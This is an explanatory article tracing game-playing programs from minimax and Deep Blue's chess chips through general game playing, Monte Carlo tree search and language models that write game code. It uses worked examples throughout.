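# How game-playing programs went from one game to many, from Deep Blue to general agents

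## What makes a game-playing program narrow

Game-playing programs choose moves in board games such as chess and Go, card games such as poker, and video games such as StarCraft. They are nearly as old as the computer. According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), Alan Turing and David Champernowne began work in 1948 on a chess program for a machine that did not yet exist, and Turing later carried out its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour per move. Games suited researchers because the rules define the legal moves and the result shows who played better.

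For decades, nearly every game-playing program played only one game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. The general-purpose models of 2026, which learn from text, images and code before anyone shows them a particular game, play games that nobody built them for. Several separate changes happened in between, and researchers have used the word "general" for almost all of them. Knowing how a program plays a game helps explain what "general" and its opposite, "narrow", can mean.

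### How a program chooses a move

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to describe completely. A state, or position, consists of the contents of the nine squares and whose turn it is. The legal moves are the empty squares. Every finished game has an outcome, such as +1 if crosses win, −1 if noughts win and 0 for a draw. A rule that gives the new state after each move completes the description. Researchers define games in much the same way. In *ZeroSumEval* (2025), a framework for making language models compete, a game consists of states, actions, an update function, a function that determines who acts next and a test for whether the game is over. The code for the players is entirely separate.

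Take this position, with crosses to move:

```
O | O | .
X | X | O
. | X | .
```

Search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Suppose a game of noughts and crosses has three empty squares, the top right and the two bottom corners, and it is crosses' turn. A win for crosses is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If crosses take either bottom corner, noughts complete the top row and win, so both moves are worth −1. If crosses take the top right, noughts can take the bottom right, which lets crosses finish a diagonal (+1), or the bottom left, which leads to a draw (0). Noughts will choose the draw, so the top right is worth 0 and is crosses' best move. This method is called minimax. It uses only the rules of the game to work back from finished games, taking the maximum value at one player's turns and the minimum at the other's.

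Searching to the end works here because the game is tiny, with at most 362,880 orders in which to fill nine squares. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, and Plaat puts the number of possible positions at around 10<sup>47</sup>. For Go the figures are about 250 moves and 10<sup>170</sup> positions. Nobody can search those games to the end, so a program has to stop early and apply an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without looking further ahead. A crude one for noughts and crosses counts the lines that contain no nought and subtracts the lines that contain no cross. In the position above, it gives the top right +2, the bottom right +1 and the bottom left 0. The top right is the correct move, but the bottom right also gets a positive score even though it loses on the next turn. Deep Blue and most chess programs of its era therefore searched a good distance ahead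 before evaluating. People who understood chess traditionally wrote the evaluation function, which counts such things as pieces and available moves.

A program can also learn its judgements. The two that matter are a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates how well things will turn out from the current position. For noughts and crosses, a plain table can hold the value of every position. All the entries start at zero, and after each game the program shifts the entry for every position that came up a little towards the result. If an entry stands at 0.2 and crosses win, a shift of one tenth of the distance to +1 makes it 0.28. After enough games the entries become a fair guide to which moves are good, provided the program sometimes tries moves that currently look inferior. This is reinforcement learning, which means learning which actions to take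 from rewards received after acting. When the program plays both sides, it is called self-play.

No table could hold an entry for every chess position, so programmers instead use a neural network, a large formula that turns an encoded position into an approximate policy and value. Everything the network learns about the game is stored in its weights, the numbers inside the formula. Training adjusts the weights over many games to bring the outputs closer to what actually happened. The network can then produce sensible outputs for positions that never came up in training.

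### What carries over when the game changes

Suppose the game changes after the noughts-and-crosses network is finished. In one variant, "reverse", the board and moves are the same, but whoever completes a line loses. In another, "large", the board is four by four and a line needs four marks.

The search and learning procedures both work for either variant once someone writes the new rules, but the learning procedure also requires another training run. That run produces a separate player, and the old one can still play only the original variant.

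A tic-tac-toe program's interface, meaning what the program receives and which actions it can take, still works for reverse tic-tac-toe, which has the same nine squares and nine possible moves. It fails on a sixteen-square board because a network with nine inputs can't accept all the squares. Video games allow much broader interfaces. A program that receives the screen image and operates a keyboard and mouse can connect to thousands of titles, but this doesn't show that it plays any of them well.

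A program's weights can also make it narrow. The old network will load into the reversed game without an error message but play horribly, because its training rewarded completing lines. One set of weights could serve both games if training had covered both and the input indicated which was being played. That still wouldn't show skill at a game missing from training. To test whether skill carries over to such a game, researchers need a held-out game, one they keep out of the initial training and use only for this test. A zero-shot test allows no further training on that game, while a fine-tuned test allows some first.

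In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that "strong performance within one game and transfer to another are separate achievements." They sort game-playing systems by what their builders reuse and what work remains for each game. The table adapts their scheme and gives one example of each kind.

| What carries over | What each game still needs | Example |
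|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and its settings | A training run, and in this example the rules | AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go |
| Solver and a formal language for games | Rules in that language, or a simulator | General Game Playing, in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games |
| Trained weights | Tests on held-out games, often fine-tuning | Gato, one network for Atari games, robotics and language |
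| A base model that adapts during use | Demonstrations, rules or time to explore | REGENT, which retrieves recorded play of the new game |

Evidence that a program is general in the sense of one row does not show that it is general in the sense of another. AlphaZero's claim to generality belongs in the top row because Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy for each game. Gato's claim belongs in the third row. A network that plays many games from its training set may still be unable to play a game outside that set.

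A "new game" can mean a map, a mode or a whole title held out from training. Luo and colleagues distinguish the three and warn against reading them as steps of rising difficulty. A new mode can overturn the rules, while two different titles can share most of their controls and goals. Reverse noughts and crosses is only a new mode, but a network trained on the ordinary game would do far worse on it than on a new title that was ordinary noughts and crosses under another name.

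### What people supply for a new game

All these kinds of reuse leave something for people to do. Across the systems in this history the work comes to seven items, though no single system needs all of them:

- The rules, in a form a computer can execute.
- A simulator, the software that runs the game and returns the next state after each move. For a video game this is usually the game itself, sometimes with changes so that it can pause or run faster.
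- An encoding of inputs and outputs: how a position or screen becomes numbers, and which number stands for which move.
- A reward. In chess the result will do. In an open-ended game such as Minecraft somebody has to decide what counts as success.
- Demonstrations, usually recordings of people playing. Training a network to copy the recorded actions is called behaviour cloning.
- A training run, with its computing time and its settings.
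- A harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and may add memory or tools.

Some of this work is clerical. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a library of board and card games for research, recommends starting a new game by copying the files of a similar one, such as tic-tac-toe. The programmer renames everything, registers the new files, and rewrites the functions until they match the new game's logic. Any program written for the library can then connect to the game, because the loop is the same for every game. *PettingZoo* (2020), a later library for several learners at once, gives that loop as follows: get the legal actions and the observation, choose an action, apply it, collect the rewards, and repeat until the game ends. A common interface saves a great deal of work for the person who writes players, but the person who adds a game still has to program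 its logic.

The harness is easy to overlook, but it can decide the result. Luo and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of 100 generated minigames in real time. With its weights unchanged, it passed 75% of the same games when they paused to wait for it. A harness can also do part of the playing. If it offers a command such as "gather wood", that command handles the walking, aiming and clicking that a program using a keyboard and mouse would have to learn. A game score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a comparison that leaves out the harness may credit a model with a programmer's work.

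Progress in this field has often meant replacing one item with another. Demonstrations can replace a reward. A network that learns to predict what follows from each action can replace the rules, but this takes more training. A model with enough prior training may need no training run for the new game, but then the harness matters more. A system that "needed no rules" or "needed no training" may therefore have needed less overall, but judging that requires counting the other six items too.

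### Two meanings of "narrow"

Most definitions of a narrow system concern its range of skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality from 0 to 5. Level 1 is mastery of one task, such as a single game, without transfer even to closely related ones. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, such as board games, and level 5 covers everything people can do with their minds. The grade doesn't depend on strength, so AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is at level 1, while ChatGPT-3.5, a far weaker game player, is at level 3. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the "Levels of AGI" scale of Morris and colleagues, which also grades generality separately from strength. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero all count as narrow on that scale, even though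 AlphaZero is rated superhuman.

The other meaning of "narrow" concerns the human work needed to adapt a system. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes narrow AI as tied to a specific set of tasks and typically needing people to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change of context. In Deep Blue's day the two properties went together, so it hardly mattered which one a definition used. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) ignores the range of tasks and calls a system narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever new circumstances call for different behaviour. By this definition, a language model that translates, writes code and plays chess is still mostly narrow, because people keep adapting it with prompts and further training.

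Neither meaning is satisfactory alone. A folder of fifty separate game programs with a menu in front has a wide range of skills but no means of taking on a fifty-first game. Kriuk's test handles that case well, but it doesn't account for the size of each intervention. Someone who types "now play draughts" into a chatbot has adapted it from outside, and so has a programmer who spends a year rewriting a chess machine. Kriuk allows degrees, so a system needing a hundred interventions is narrower than one needing ten, but the typed sentence and the year of rewriting still count as one intervention each.

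A narrow system performs well at one task or a small family of tasks and cannot do others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. A general method is a procedure that can produce good players of many games, even if each player handles only one. The players a general method produces can therefore all be narrow, as AlphaZero's were.

### Generality as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to counting skills at all. He argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data, and that no one can tell from the skill alone how they produced it. His example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possibility. It never loses, but it does not generalise, because no position can be new to it. People reasonably assume that a strong human chess player is good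 at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program's skill, Chollet says, instead shows the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

Chollet proposes to measure intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The task should also be new to the developers, who could otherwise study it in advance and do the adapting themselves. Chollet therefore criticizes collections of test games such as the Atari titles, because even a larger collection measures skill rather than intelligence if developers know the games beforehand.

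*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, the kind in his ARC-AGI benchmarks, rather than general intelligence. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, at least widens the class. It consists of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It scores systems on how efficiently they act compared with people.

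Another difficulty with Chollet's measure is that a system can learn inefficiently and still have a wide range. The measure would rate a system that learned ten thousand tasks very slowly, from an enormous amount of data, below a quick learner that has so far picked up three. That may be correct as a ranking of intelligence, but the number of tasks a system can already perform also matters to anyone who has to decide what it might do on a new one.

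## Deep Blue and chess knowledge built into hardware

Deep Blue was the last in a line of chess machines that Feng-hsiung Hsu began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. He and three fellow students built the first, ChipTest, from parts worth no more than about $1,000. Their next machine, Deep Thought, beat Bent Larsen in 1988, the first time a machine had beaten a grandmaster in tournament play. Three of the four then moved to IBM. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two exhibition games in 1989, beat the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, and lost to the second 3½–2½ in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, compare the machines as follows.

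| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

### Alpha-beta pruning

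A chess position has about 35 possible moves, so speed alone adds little search depth. Chess programs of the period therefore relied on alpha-beta pruning, which finds the same move as minimax but skips positions that cannot affect the choice.

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) shows how pruning works on a tree with eight final positions. The program can play A or B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the program then chooses between two moves. A higher score is better for the program.

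| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Scores of the two positions the program can then reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 |

After A1, the program would choose the position that scores 5. The first position after A2 scores 6, so A2 gives the program at least 6, and the opponent will prefer A1 whatever the second position scores. The program can therefore skip the second position, which scores 1. Move A is worth 5. After B1 the program would get 9, but after B2 it would get only 3, so the opponent would choose B2 and move B is worth 3. The program plays A after scoring seven of the eight positions.

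Looking at the moves in a better order saves more. If the program examines B2 before B1, it finds that B is worth at most 3, which is less than the 5 it already has from A, so it can ignore B1. It then scores only five positions, the fewest possible in a tree of this shape. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that with W moves in every position and a search D moves deep, perfect ordering leaves W<sup>⌈D/2⌉</sup> + W<sup>⌊D/2⌋</sup> − 1 final positions to score instead of W<sup>D</sup>, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For 35 moves and a depth of 12, that is about 3.7 billion instead of 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, although alpha-beta saves nothing with the worst possible ordering.

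### One move, from start to finish

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue moved a bishop to the square e4 on its 37th move. Kasparov thought only the best players in the world could find that move, and he suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine.

Deep Blue had played the game's first seventeen moves without a search. Nine came from the opening book, a hand-made list of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves, mostly the work of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The other eight came from the extended book, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a move a bonus of up to half a pawn if strong players had chosen it often, recently and with good results. When one move's bonus was far ahead of the others, Deep Blue could play it at once. By move 37, neither book covered the position.

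Deep Blue began such a move by setting a time limit. Each player had two hours for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes per move. The master processor, one of the machine's 30 general-purpose processors, set the values of the evaluation features to suit the stage of the game and loaded them into the chess chips.

The search then went one ply deep (a ply is a move by one player), then two, then three, and so on, a method called iterative deepening. The shallow searches took little time, and the program used their results to choose which moves to try first in the next round, because alpha-beta is more efficient when it tries good moves early. They also ensured that the machine had a move ready when time ran out. A transposition table stored the results for positions already searched, so the program didn't repeat the work when a different order of moves led to the same position.

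The master processor handled the first few rounds almost alone, but deeper searches were split three ways. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives a 12-ply example. The master searched the first four plies, all 30 processors, including the master, searched the resulting positions four plies deeper, and the 480 chess chips, 16 to each processor, searched the last four. Every four plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, so the software controlled the first two thirds of the depth but handled less than 1% of the positions.

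A chip received a position and a test value, and determined only whether the position was better or worse than that value. This simplified form of alpha-beta needs less circuitry and can prune more. In Marsland's tree, a program testing whether B is worth more than 5 can stop searching B1 as soon as it finds the 9, without scoring the 7. At full depth, the chip kept searching captures and certain checks until the position was quiet, because a score taken halfway through a queen exchange would be badly wrong. It then applied the evaluation function, and the results went back up the tree to the master.

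Deep Blue searched some lines far deeper than 12 plies. When a player had only one good move, the software gave that player's side some credit, often a fraction of a ply. Once a side had at least two plies of credit, the program could use the excess to search further down that line. A credit of 2.5 plies allowed one extra ply, and 3.25 allowed two. Campbell and colleagues later gave the position before the 37th move to a version of Deep Blue with a single general-purpose processor. In the twelfth round, the software had to search at least eight plies, and its longest line reached 23. The team estimated that the chips extended the deepest lines to between 29 and 39 plies.

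Deep Blue had first preferred to move its queen to b6, which won material. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that the score for that move then fell, because Kasparov would gain a lot in return. A drop of 0.15 pawns was enough to make the program search past its normal limit, and it spent roughly 15 minutes on the move. It found that the bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks. Schaeffer and Plaat see no mystery in this, since the search was deep enough to find it all. Later in the game, Deep Blue made an error that allowed a draw slightly too deep for it to find. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

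Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches of more than a minute during the 1997 match. Hsu gives a figure of 200 million, which the team's joint account describes as typical of quiet positions. In three minutes, the machine searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, not counting extensions.

### Where the chess was

The chip's move generator was an array of 64 cells, one for each square of the board, with wires between them that followed the ways chess pieces move. Cells on the third rank had extra circuits for the pawn's opening move of two squares. To find a capture, every cell that held one of the moving side's pieces sent signals in the directions in which that piece attacks. A bishop's signal, for example, travelled diagonally through empty squares until it reached a piece. Among the enemy pieces that received a signal, the circuit selected the most valuable,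 with the queen first. That piece's square then sent signals outwards as if it held a piece that could move in every way, and the circuit picked the least valuable attacker they reached, with pawns first. Taking a queen with a pawn is usually a good idea, so this also gave the alpha-beta search a sensible order in which to try captures.

The evaluation function was on the same chip. It recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up their values. A fast part summed the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stood on, in a single clock cycle. If the result was not decisive, a slower part scanned the board one file (column) at a time for features such as king safety, pins and weak pawns.

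Rooks give an idea of the detail. A rook is stronger on a file without pawns in its way, and the chip looked up a value for each side's rooks on each file. The value depended on:

- whether there was an enemy pawn on the file;
- which of four kinds of obstacle or protection the rooks faced;
- whether the side had a pawn of its own there;
- whether it had no rooks, one or two in front of its own pawns;
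- how close the file was to the centre.

That makes 192 combinations for each side, each with its own entry, and further settings increased the value if the rooks put pressure on the enemy king. As an exception, if a pawn blocking the file could capture an enemy pawn, the rooks got about half the value of an open file, because the file might soon open. Campbell and colleagues call this exception critically important in the second game of 1997.

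The team could change a feature's weight in software, and did so between games of the match, but adding a feature meant designing and manufacturing a new chip. They had tried a software patch on Deep Thought 2, whose hardware could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, a pattern that makes a draw much more likely. The patch slowed the machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. ChipTest's search hardware even lacked some of the rules of chess. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that they left out castling and repeated positions to finish the machine in seven weeks, so only the first few plies, which ran on an ordinary computer, took them into account. Deep Blue's chips could connect to an external programmable circuit that could have recognised new features, but the team never had time to use it.

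Moving the machine to another game would have been much harder. Draughts fits on the same board, but a draughts piece captures by jumping over its victim and may continue with further jumps, whereas the chip's circuits look for captures that land on the victim's square. Draughts also has no rooks, bishops or castled kings, so the tables for scoring them would have been useless. People would have had to design a new move generator and evaluation function, build new chips to hold them, and supply new opening and endgame data. Hsu ends a set of slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, by suggesting shogi, or Japanese chess, as the next target. In his 1999 article, he explains that the skills used to create Deep Blue could conquer other games, but he does not suggest that Deep Blue itself could.

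### From the first match to the second

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues planned a machine that would search a billion positions a second, and thought the added speed alone might make it stronger than any human player. Kasparov disagreed, arguing that the very best players could prepare for a machine's weaknesses. The 1996 match supported his view. The score was level after four games, but by then he had identified Deep Blue's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily.

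The team decided that the search was good enough and left the code that divided it among the processors largely alone. They more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of the fifteen months between the matches on the evaluation function. The new chip recognised over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. Many of the additions addressed problems from the Kasparov games or from test games against Benjamin, who worked on the project full-time from August 1996. The team set nearly all the weights by hand. One automatic tool found features, such as rooks on files, whose best weight would not settle, which suggested that they needed redesigning. Another showed that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low. Deep Thought's builders had relied more on automation, fitting most of its roughly 120 evaluation parameters to 900 master games.

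The best evidence that this work helped comes from a hardware fault early in 1997, which slowed a single test chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a PC. The chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all. Hsu reports that it repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in how those programs judged positions. Ten games is a small sample, and the chip's search also differed from theirs, but raw speed can't explain the result. The match against Kasparov is weaker evidence because it lasted only six games, and he lost the last in 19 moves after a well-known opening mistake.

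### What was not specific to chess

Alpha-beta needs very little information about the game. In Marsland's version, only four functions are specific to chess. They list the moves, make a move, take back a move and score a position. The rest can be used for another two-player game of the same kind if those four are replaced.

Researchers were already using the same search methods in different games. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) compared three tournament programs: Phoenix for chess, Chinook for draughts and Keyano for Othello. All three used iterative deepening, transposition tables and the same variant of alpha-beta that Deep Blue's software later used. Othello averages about 10 moves per position and draughts only 3, far fewer than chess. Yet in most positions where one good move was enough to stop the search, each program tried such a move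 first. The benefit of transposition tables varied more by game. They cut the smallest possible search tree to a quarter of its size in chess at nine plies and to a ninth in draughts at fifteen. They saved less in Othello because a single move can change many squares, so the same moves in a different order often lead to a different position.

Some of Deep Blue's search extensions make sense in many games, such as looking deeper when a player has only one good move, but others, such as looking deeper when a pawn nears promotion, make sense only in chess and its relatives. The general techniques have lasted well, and Stockfish, one of today's strongest chess programs, still uses alpha-beta. But people still had to work out what makes a position good, so researchers in general game playing later complained that the programmers do the interesting analysis for programs like Deep Blue.

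## Programs that are given the rules of an unfamiliar game

Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, turned the complaint about programmers doing the analysis into a puzzle. In *METAGAME* (1992), he imagines a researcher who will soon receive the rules of a game already known to a group of strong players. The researcher has a fixed time to write a program and earns money for each win against the group. If the game turns out to be chess, experts on game programs can recommend the latest version of Deep Thought. For most other games they can only recommend a fast search, which is little use without an evaluation function that the researcher must work out alone. Programs that learned were not much better, because most of them learned from strong opponents, so the researcher would first have to find a human expert.

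Pell also doubted that two novice programs could learn chess by playing each other. Promoting a pawn takes many careful moves, so it would happen too rarely for either program to learn that an advanced pawn is valuable. This was a reasonable worry in 1992, although AlphaZero later learned chess by playing itself.

Pitrat (1998) and Michael Genesereth of Stanford University, in IEEE Spectrum, raised the same doubt about whose intelligence a single-game program displays.

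### Piece values from the rules alone

Pell proposed a tournament of games that did not exist when the competitors wrote their programs. A publicly available generator would produce the games, and each program would receive the rules with no further help from its author. Pell suggested 24 hours for analysis, 20 minutes to play each game and three minutes between games. If human designers had invented the games instead, nobody would have known what sort of game to prepare for.

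Pell's *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes a game generator that covers most aspects of chess, shogi, Chinese chess and draughts. The generator randomly chooses features such as the size of the board and how the pieces move. Pell's game-playing program, METAGAMER, read the rules of one of these games and built an evaluation function for a standard search.

Part of that job was deciding how much each piece was worth. *deriving piece values from mobility* (1993), Pell's post to an internet discussion group, gives the program's results for chess. METAGAMER first counted the moves a piece could make on an otherwise empty board, both from its best square and on average. It then calculated the piece's "eventual mobility", which counts every square the piece could ever reach but gives less weight to squares that take more moves. The rook's figure of 20.25 fits a count of 1 for its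 own square, a half for each of the 14 squares one move away and a quarter for each of the other 49. A piece's value was the sum of four numbers, the best-square and average figures for each of the two measures.

| Piece | Moves, best square | Moves, average | Eventual mobility, best | Eventual mobility, average | Total | Total scaled to queen = 9 | Usual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
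| Pawn | 1 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.75 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knight | 8 | 5.25 | 14.81 | 11.81 | 39.9 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Bishop | 13 | 8.75 | 12.00 | 10.94 | 44.7 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Rook | 14 | 14.00 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 68.5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Queen | 27 | 22.75 | 23.50 | 22.44 | 95.7 | 9.0 | 9 |

The order is sensible, though the pawn gets half its usual value because these sums leave out its chance of becoming a queen. The method also works for pieces that Pell had not analysed. When the mathematician Noam Elkies asked about a piece that moves as either a knight or a bishop, METAGAMER valued it at 76.7, more than a rook. It gave no such value to pieces that move by hopping over others, because its sums are done for an empty board.

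METAGAMER did not learn from experience, but according to Pell's thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), it played each game competitively the first time. The program now analyzed each game itself, using general knowledge about chess-like games that Pell had supplied. This knowledge included the idea that mobile pieces are valuable, and it would not have helped much with poker.

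### The General Game Playing competition

In 2005 Genesereth's group at Stanford started an annual competition that was not limited to chess-like games. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reviews its first eight years. Between 10 and 15 programs entered each year. They played puzzles, two-player games and games for larger groups, including draughts on a cylindrical board and noughts and crosses on nine boards at once. All the games were finite, with no dice or hidden cards. Programs typically had 5 or 10 minutes to study the rules and then one minute per move, without human help.

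The rules arrive in the Game Description Language (GDL), a logical language that treats a position as a list of true facts. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, use noughts and crosses as their example. Three of its statements look like this:

| Statement in GDL | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(init (cell 1 1 b))` | At the start, the square at row 1, column 1 is blank. |
| `(<= (legal ?w (mark ?x ?y)) (true (cell ?x ?y b)) (true (control ?w)))` | A player may mark a square if it is blank and it is that player's turn. |
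| `(<= (goal xplayer 100) (line x))` | Crosses score 100 if there is a line of crosses. |

Other statements define a winning line, the position after each move and the end of the game. The rules of noughts and crosses take fewer than 50 lines of code, while those of chess can take several hundred. Competition organisers disguise words such as "cell" and "mark" so that a program can't recognise a familiar game by its vocabulary.

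Like METAGAMER, the early winners combined a minimax search with general measures of a good position, such as how many moves each side has. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, played practice games during its preparation time to decide how much weight to give each measure. The 2006 final was a version of draughts with forced moves, and Cluneplayer gave heavy weight to limiting its opponent's choices. The best way it could find to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without being able to recapture.

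### Monte Carlo tree search

CadiaPlayer, which Björnsson and Finnsson wrote at Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 without any evaluation function. It used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that had recently made Go programs much stronger. The program plays a large number of imaginary games from the current position and keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, with their average results. Each imaginary game has four steps:

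1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulation: it plays random moves from there until the game ends.
4. Backing up: it returns through the positions it visited in the tree, adds one to each count and includes the final result in each average.

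The score in the selection step comes from a rule called UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees):

score = Q(s, a) + C × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of move a in position s, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried move a there. The second term is a bonus for moves with few trials, scaled by the constant C. The program tries any untried move first.

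Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and C is 1. After ten imaginary games from a position with three possible moves, the figures might be:

| Move | Games | Wins | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The program tries the right-hand move next, because one loss is weak evidence that the move is bad. If the program loses again, the right-hand move's score drops to 1.09 and the left-hand move's rises to 1.30, so it tries the left-hand move in the following game. Over many games, the program examines good moves deeply and mostly ignores poor ones. When its time is up, CadiaPlayer makes the move with the highest average result. It keeps a separate tree for each player because the players' goals in a GDL game may not be directly opposed.

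This method needs only the legal moves, the position after each move, and the score at the end. A GDL description contains all of these, so CadiaPlayer could start on a new game without anyone deciding what makes a position good. Random games are informative because the side with the better position tends to win more of them, even when both sides play badly. According to CADIA, the laboratory that developed the program, the 2007 preliminaries involved over 40 games in eight days. By 2013 almost every program in the field used some form of MCTS.

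Random play is less reliable when a position has only one good move, because a random player will usually miss it. Finnsson and Björnsson later wrote that chess-like games had been particularly hard for such programs. They improved CadiaPlayer by having it learn during play which moves tended to work well and favour them in its simulated games. AlphaZero's tree search replaces the random games with evaluations from a neural network, which must be trained for each game.

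### General players against specialists

A human won the first demonstration match against a competition-winning program, but Genesereth and Björnsson report that the computer won every later match up to 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty. These matches do not show that the programs played at championship level, and IEEE Spectrum did not expect general players to compete with specialised programs at Go or two-player poker.

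Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing*. They trained a separate value network for each game, using up to two hours of play between MCTS programs, and tested it against plain UCT search. Across 13 combinations of game and board size, the trained players averaged 75% when both sides ran 600 simulations per move. Their average fell to 47% when the untrained search had ten times as many simulations. In the connection game Hex, on a nine-by-nine board, they scored only 10% even with equal simulations. On average, a little training for one game helped roughly as much as a tenfold increase in search. The advantage would shrink if both sides had equal time, because a random game ran much faster than the network. The training was very short, so these results do not show how far ahead a serious specialist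 would be.

### The same idea in video games

*General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes GVGAI, a similar competition for arcade-style games that began in 2014. People write the games in a video game description language, specifying how objects behave, what happens when they collide and how a player wins. By 2020 there were more than 180 games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020).

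Programs in GVGAI do not usually see these descriptions. In the planning contests, they receive a simulator of the game, known as a forward model. *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games* (2019) gives the time limit as 40 milliseconds per action. A learning contest provided no forward model, so programs had to learn from repeated play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) counts more than 200 entries to the planning contests but describes the entries to the first learning contest as few and simple, which suggests that the planning programs relied heavily on the simulator.

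### Language models that turn rules into code

In both competitions, someone had to write each game in a formal language before any program could play it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They supplied the rules in English and records of five games played with random moves, and asked it to write a Python program that behaved like the game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the idea to smaller models, requires each program to include the usual parts of a game definition and a function that shows each player only what that player is allowed to see.

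Gemini's first attempt could contain mistakes, so the system turned the recorded games into tests. Each test checked whether the program reproduced a recorded detail, such as the next position or the reward. The system sent failures back to Gemini for correction until the program passed every test or the system reached its limit of 500 attempts. MCTS then used the resulting program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

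The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly. A second opponent used the same kind of search on the real game code. The table gives the results for the five games without hidden information, with 100 matches in each seat.

| Game | Wins over Gemini, moving first / second | Of these, by forfeit | Wins over search on the real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 8 / 7 |
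| Connect Four | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 | 69 / 28 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 37 |
| Generalised chess | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 | 18 / 49 |

Connect Four is good evidence for the method, because the search won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit. In backgammon, Gemini forfeited every game by failing to supply a valid move, and the test did not list the legal moves for it, so that result is not the same kind of evidence. All the remaining games of ordinary noughts and crosses were draws.

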